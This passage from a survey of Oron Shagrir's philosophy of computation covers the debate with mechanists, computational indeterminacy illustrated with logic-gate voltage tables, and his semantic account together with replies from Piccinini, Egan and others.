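In 2011 Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued that explanations of this abstract kind are sketches of mechanisms. A sketch leaves out some of the physical structure and becomes a full mechanistic explanation when scientists fill in the gaps. They applied this to both Marr's computational and algorithmic levels. If they are right, the higher levels are useful stages of research but provide no separate explanation.

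Shagrir and Bechtel agreed that knowing the function narrows the search for a mechanism. But they replied that the computational level relates the function to the environment, so it is not an incomplete description of the mechanism. Adding more neurons to the description would never show that most surfaces are smooth. They also denied that an algorithm has to be a sketch, because it can describe every operation in a mechanism completely without identifying the parts that perform them. Bechtel is himself a mechanist, so their objection was to the claim that mechanisms provide the whole explanation.

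*Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, a post on a philosophy blog, makes a different criticism. It points out that one can describe what a system's inputs and outputs stand for whether or not the system computes, so such a description is not especially computational. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the outward-looking "why" to explain what computation is. It is a less serious problem for the narrower claim that a full explanation of vision has to mention the environment.

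Piccinini later gave computational explanations a higher status, arguing in 2015 that they can be complete mechanistic explanations, since even an abstract description limits what physical structures could fit it. In his 2022 book, Shagrir replied with the example of a network that solves the *n*-queens puzzle, in which *n* queens must be placed on an *n* × *n* chessboard so that none attacks another. The network has one cell for each square, and an active cell stands for a queen. One can work out what each cell will do next from the cells and their connections, but this does not explain why the network eventually settles down, or why it settles on a solution. Explaining that requires a single number, the network's "energy", which depends on the state of the whole network and is lowest exactly when the queens are correctly placed.

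Craver had defended the mechanistic view of similar networks by arguing that they still consist of interacting parts. Shagrir was willing to call the explanation partly mechanistic, but he argued that an important part of it does not divide the network into components, and that this part is computational too.

### One hierarchy or two

In *Integrating computation into the mechanistic hierarchy in the cognitive and neural sciences*, Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir (2019) examined how computational and physical descriptions fit together. Mechanists explain a thing by its parts, and those parts by smaller parts. A computer contains processors and memory, which contain registers, which contain logic gates. A gate operates on 0s and 1s, and in the hardware a voltage from 0 to 5 might count as 0 and one from 5 to 10 as 1. The voltages implement the digits but are not parts of them, so the step from computation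 to hardware differs from the step from a whole to its parts.

Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir considered two ways of dealing with this. Each level of a single hierarchy could include both computational and physical properties, which suits the view that computational explanations are sketches. Or there could be two hierarchies, one of computations and one of the physical parts that implement them. The second option makes it easier to understand how a brain and an electronic computer could perform the same computation.

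They tested both pictures on Q-learning, a method of learning from rewards that researchers use in computers and as a model of the brain. The learner keeps an estimate *V* of the reward each action will bring. After receiving a reward *R*, it updates the estimate for the action it chose:

new V = V + α(R − V)

Here α is the learning rate. If the learner expected 4 points and got 10, the error is 6, and with α = 0.5 the new estimate is 7. Another part of the model selects the next action. This is usually one with a high estimate but sometimes another, so that the learner does not give up on a good option after a bad start. Neuroscientists have linked the error to dopamine cells in the midbrain, the estimates to the striatum, and the selection to the pallidum.

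Research practice supported both pictures. Researchers have looked for the learning rate in the brain without first establishing where the brain performs the larger calculation it belongs to. This looks more like matching two hierarchies than taking one mechanism apart. But researchers also use findings about the brain to choose between computational models, which suggests that the two kinds of description belong together. Finding cells that encode the value of actions, for example, would favour Q-learning over models that adjust choices directly. This evidence is uncertain, however, and the paper cites an article in which Elber-Dorozko and Yonatan Loewenstein re-examined it.

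Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir were more confident that computational models are not merely incomplete descriptions of the brain. In a 2012 experiment, Lung-Hao Tai and colleagues stimulated cells in the striatum, which biased the choices that followed. They interpreted the stimulation as mimicking a change in the value of an action. Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir argued that if the model were only a partial description of the causes, researchers would not have needed it to interpret an experiment that revealed the causes directly.

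This is good evidence of how neuroscientists currently reason. A mechanist could still answer that neuroscientists use the model because they do not yet know enough about the circuit between the stimulated cells and the choice. Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir acknowledged that the research might be too preliminary to show what a finished explanation will look like, and that reinforcement learning is only one example.

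## The 2022 book and the dispute over what a system computes

In his papers on the brain, Shagrir asks why scientists treat some systems as computers at all. He also argues, in his semantic account, that what a system represents helps determine which function it computes. He first defended this view at length in 2001 and made it the centre of his 2022 book. Most of his critics accept that computers usually represent things but deny that this affects what the computers compute.

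### One gate, two functions

A two-input OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, whereas an AND gate outputs 1 only if both are. Whether a physical gate computes OR or AND can depend on which voltage counts as 1. Suppose a gate's output is high when at least one input is high, and low when both inputs are low. The gate computes OR if high voltage counts as 1, and AND if low voltage does.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | High as 1 (OR) | Low as 1 (AND) |
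|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| high, low | high | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| low, high | high | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The gate behaves identically in both cases, yet one reading gives the truth table for OR and the other the truth table for AND.

In *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, a comment on a 2025 book by Frances Egan, Shagrir connects this gate to a robot arm with two sensors, which detect pressure on the left and right sides of its grasping surface. In one arrangement, a high input represents pressure on one side, and a high output represents pressure on at least one side. The arm moves if either sensor detects pressure, and the OR function explains why. In the other arrangement, low inputs represent pressure, and a low output represents pressure on both sides. The arm now moves only if both sensors detect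 pressure, and the AND function explains why. Since the gate is the same in both arrangements, Shagrir concludes that something outside it must determine which function it computes, and he proposes that this is what the voltages represent.

### Moving the boundary between 0 and 1

Swapping the labels leaves the same voltages grouped together. In *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001), Shagrir described a gate for which the groups themselves can change. It works with voltages from 0 to 10:

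- If both inputs are above 5 volts, the output is 5–10 volts.
- If both inputs are below 2.5 volts, the output is 0–2.5 volts.
- In every other case, the output is 2.5–5 volts.

One can count voltages below 5 volts as 0 and those above it as 1, or put the boundary at 2.5 volts instead. In the table, "low" means below 2.5 volts, "middle" means 2.5–5 and "high" means above 5. The order of the inputs makes no difference.

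| Inputs | Output | Boundary at 5 V (AND) | Boundary at 2.5 V (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, middle | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, low | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The choice matters more when gates are combined. Shagrir paired this gate with another that has three ranges. With the boundary at 5 volts, the second gate outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. Together the gates add two binary digits, with the AND gate supplying the left digit of the sum and the second gate the right. Given 1 and 1, they produce 10, which is two in binary. With the boundary at 2.5 volts, both gates compute OR, and the pair no longer adds, because 1 and 1 now produce 11.

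This claim is much weaker than John Searle's. Searle held that even the wall behind him was running a word-processing program, because some pattern in its molecules matched the program's structure. Shagrir claimed only that some physical systems have more than one such structure.

### From indeterminacy to content

Copeland named the phenomenon computational indeterminacy. Shagrir built what he calls the "master argument" for the semantic account on it. In the 2022 version, it runs as follows:

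1. A physical system may implement several formal structures at once, such as different arrangements of logic gates.
2. In classifying what the system computes, one may have to count one of these structures in one context and another in a different context.
3. Something must therefore determine which structure counts in a given context.
4. What determines it is, at least in part, the content of the system's states.

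It follows that what a system computes depends partly on what it represents.

The gates establish the first step. For the second, Shagrir imagined two people, Mary and Paul, whose visual systems judge depth by the same procedure. One of Mary's neurons happens to have three stable ranges, so her visual system also implements a structure that Paul's does not. A vision scientist would ignore this difference and describe both systems the same way. If every implemented structure counted, small physical differences between brains could prevent any computational theory of vision from applying to more than one person. This is a good reason to let the task determine which structure matters. Shagrir added that scientists choose which task to study, but their choice does not affect whether the visual system performs it.

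The voltages are the same whichever structure one picks, so they cannot determine which one the system computes. Shagrir argued by elimination that content does. He argued that the mechanisms carrying information into the system do not matter, since engineers could replace them with different ones that deliver the same information. That left the features of the environment, or of conscious experience, that go with the system's states, and he took both to be matters of content. The argument works only if his list of alternatives is complete, and several critics have proposed additions.

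On this account, the only aspect of content that matters is which physical states share the same content, whatever that content is. Suppose a neuron fires at 0–5 millivolts when the animal sees something green and at 5–10 millivolts when it sees something red. The boundary between the two states then belongs at 5 millivolts, and it would stay there if the neuron distinguished round objects from rectangular ones instead. Shagrir differed here from the philosopher Tyler Burge, who had argued that specific contents such as being green are part of a computational description.

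Shagrir returned to the argument in *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2018, in print 2020) to answer critics who accepted indeterminacy but rejected his conclusion. He also allowed that the states that would have to settle what a system computes sometimes have no content. He holds that what the system computes is "truly" indeterminate in those cases.

### The argument of the book

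*The Nature of Physical Computation* makes the master argument part of a larger case. In the first part, Shagrir argues that the mathematical theory of computability, including Turing machines and algorithms, has little to do with what makes a physical system a computer.

The second part examines three accounts of computation that do not appeal to content, at least for physical systems. Robert Cummins held that a system computes a function by going through the steps of a procedure for it. Shagrir objects, as he had in 2006, that this requirement is either too strict or too loose. David Chalmers held that computing is implementing an automaton, an abstract machine whose changes of state match the system's causal organisation. Shagrir agrees that a computer must implement some formal structure but does not think this is enough. Gualtiero Piccinini adds that the system must have computing as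 its function, but Shagrir doubts that this is what Chalmers's account is missing.

In the third part he bases his account on representation instead, and adds a condition from his work on the brain. A system computes if it implements a formal structure, its inputs and outputs represent things, and the relation between inputs and outputs mirrors a relation between the things they represent. The network that holds the eyes in position meets all three conditions.

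### Function instead of content

Piccinini's mechanistic account is the main rival to Shagrir's. It defines a computing system as a mechanism whose function is to manipulate vehicles according to a rule. The vehicles must be "medium-independent", meaning that different materials could play the same part. On this account, planetary systems do not compute because they have no function, and stomachs do not because digestion depends on particular chemicals. Piccinini thinks that some systems compute without representing anything. He also wants what a computer computes to be a matter of fact, so it cannot depend on what the computer's symbols mean, because the symbols in a laptop mean only what people take them to mean.

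In his *Review of Physical Computation*, Shagrir ranked Piccinini's 2015 book among the best on the foundations of computation and described the mechanistic account as perhaps the "received view". But he pointed out that functions, rules and medium-independence also appear in non-mechanistic accounts, and that a mechanistic account could, in principle, include content.

Piccinini accepts that something outside a system helps determine what it computes, but denies that this has to be content. It can instead be what the system is connected to, such as a keyboard and display, or sense organs and muscles. If the three-range gate drives an arm that moves only when the output is high, we can tell that the gate computes AND without knowing what the voltages represent.

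Shagrir replied that the movements can be indeterminate too. Suppose a high output causes a large movement, a middle output a medium one and a low output none. The gate computes AND if only large movements count as movement, and OR if medium ones count as well. He conceded that a functional account extending into the environment might resolve such cases, but thought nobody had yet shown how.

Nir Fresco, Marc Artiga and Marty Wolf took this approach in a 2025 article on function and computation. According to Shagrir, they appeal to facts about the environment because the indeterminacy can spread through the whole system. He lists their proposal as an alternative to his own but does not argue against it. The proposal is attractive because a device for picking large apples has not done its job when a medium movement reaches a small one. A defender of the semantic account could answer that this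 kind of environmental function is already close to content.

In his other reply to Piccinini, Shagrir described a case in which function and content conflict. The gate's middle and high outputs represent oranges and its low output represents apples, but only a high output moves the arm. Explaining how the system tells apples from oranges requires OR, although the arm's movement fits AND. Shagrir called this argument brief and tentative. It supports the view that content helps explain how a system classifies things, but he did not deny that AND could explain the movement. A mechanist could therefore say that the gate performs both computations and that the scientist's question determines which one is relevant.

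### A more basic computation

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Joe Dewhurst avoid the choice between OR and AND by leaving the mathematical interpretation out of the computation. For Dewhurst, a gate's physical mechanism, including its voltages, determines what it computes. Coelho Mollo objected that two devices working at different voltages could then never perform the same computation. He proposed a more abstract description that labels the three voltage ranges A, B and C and records which output follows from which inputs. Under either proposal, the gate has one computational identity that does not depend on content, and OR and AND are descriptions that people may find useful.

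Shagrir argued that the rival view makes it too hard for two systems to compute the same thing. Suppose a factory makes a batch of sensors that all do their job by computing AND, and some turn out to have three stable ranges instead of two. He thinks people would still regard the sensors as computationally equivalent. The rival view implies that they are not equivalent, and that a sensor that also distinguished 0–1 volt from 1.5–3 volts would perform yet another computation. Dewhurst acknowledged that this was "a serious issue" and was unsure how best to answer it. Coelho Mollo accepted the consequence, because a device with three ranges can do more than one with two.

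Shagrir also appealed to scientific practice. Scientists explain how a device adds by showing that it combines particular logic gates, and they do not withdraw the explanation if the gates turn out to have extra states. This practice strongly supports his view if a theory of computation has to fit scientists' explanations. But Coelho Mollo and Dewhurst can accept those explanations, and both allow that content may help determine which logical function a gate performs. They deny only that this function is the gate's computational identity, so part of the disagreement is over what to call computational.

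### The exchange with Egan

Egan cannot avoid the problem in the same way, because mathematical functions are central to her theory. In *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), she holds that a computational theory specifies the function a system computes and the vehicles that carry its mathematical values. She treats specific content, such as pressure on the left side of a robot's hand, as only a gloss on the theory, but regards the computational structures as fully real.

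Shagrir used the robot arm to argue that these views conflict. If specific content determines whether the gate computes OR or AND, and specific content is only a gloss, then the computation is also partly a gloss. He agreed with Egan that a computational theory need not mention specific content, but he claimed that content helps fix the mathematical function the theory mentions.

Egan answered in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that causal facts determine what the gate computes. How the gate responds to its inputs depends on its internal organisation, and outside facts determine which voltages it receives. These facts may make it natural to describe the voltages as representing pressure, but the description does not explain the arm's behaviour. She argued that specifying what the gate does at different voltages leaves nothing about its computation indeterminate.

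She is right that one can describe both arrangements completely without the word "represent". But the gate responds to voltages in the same way in both, so those responses cannot determine whether it computes OR or AND. The connections to the sensors and the arm have to determine that, which brings her close to Piccinini and leaves her open to the objection about medium movements. Shagrir's position also has a difficulty. If a voltage represents pressure simply because pressure causes it, the facts he calls semantic are the same ones that Egan calls causal. He had considered a similar possibility in his book and held that content still counts as content when one can analyse it in other terms. That defends the semantic account, but the remaining disagreement is narrower than the exchange suggests.

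### Colombo's review

In the book, Shagrir requires an account of computation to treat computation as at least partly objective. Matteo Colombo, a philosopher at Tilburg, found this the most contentious of the book's requirements in his 2023 review, *Oron Shagrir’s The Nature of Physical Computation*. Shagrir divides the requirement into two claims, that some computing systems have only observer-independent computational properties and that every computing system has at least some.

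Shagrir's examples of wholly objective systems are minds and brains. Colombo objected that whether minds and brains compute is still an open question, so there may be no such systems. Laptops seem to be good examples of partly objective systems, but it is unclear which of their computational properties are independent of observers. Shagrir holds that a laptop's internal design is not essential to its being a computer, and that its data have content only because designers and users interpret them. This objection is serious for a semantic account, because if content helps determine what a laptop computes, then so do the people who supply the content. Shagrir himself had written that computational properties might turn out not to be objective at all.

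Colombo nevertheless judged the final account scientifically informed and "certainly not subjective". He found the chapter on mirroring the most interesting and praised the book's clear writing and close attention to scientific practice.

### The work on indeterminacy

Indeterminacy has since become a subject in its own right, and philosophers can study it without accepting the semantic account. In *The indeterminacy of computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) argued that, except in special cases, a physical system's behaviour does not determine what function it computes. They therefore advised caution in claiming that a group of neurons computes a particular function. They also proved that in a system of five or more gates, each with two readings, the chance that both readings give the same overall function is close to zero.

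Shagrir wrote two papers with Fresco and Philippos Papayannopoulos in 2022. *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* separated the problem of how to group physical states, illustrated by the three-range gate, from the problem of how to interpret the groups, illustrated by the robot arm. Solving one need not solve the other. The other paper, published in *Biology and Philosophy*, was about scientific practice, where scientists often face several physical hypotheses that fit the same evidence but still have rational ways to choose between them. The paper argued that the same methods can single out one computational description of a cognitive system.

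With Jens Harbecke, Shagrir has applied indeterminacy to an older problem about the mind. People ordinarily think that someone takes an umbrella because of what they believe about the weather. But if the brain's computations respond only to physical or formal features of its states, the content of the belief seems to make no difference. In *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, Harbecke and Shagrir (2026) argue that because one physical state can realise several formal structures, content can be causally relevant even though the computation does not respond to it. They take no position on exactly how such higher-level causes relate to physical ones, and a sceptic is likely to challenge them on this point.

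Copeland and Shagrir wrote a book on the subject, *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, for a wider audience. Cambridge University Press scheduled it for online publication on July 27, 2026, and booksellers expected the 75-page hardback on August 31. Both dates have passed, but the listings predate them, so they do not confirm that the book has appeared.

According to the publisher's summary, indeterminacy occurs when a system potentially computes several functions and "there is no fact of the matter" about which one it actually computes. This sounds stronger than Shagrir's 2022 view that content can determine which function a system computes. The two are compatible if the summary means that nothing within the system determines the function. The chapter titles support this reading. Copeland and Shagrir devote two chapters to "indeterminacy deniers", including "internalists", and the last to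 "Computational identity and ecologism", which suggests that they appeal to a system's surroundings to settle what it computes.
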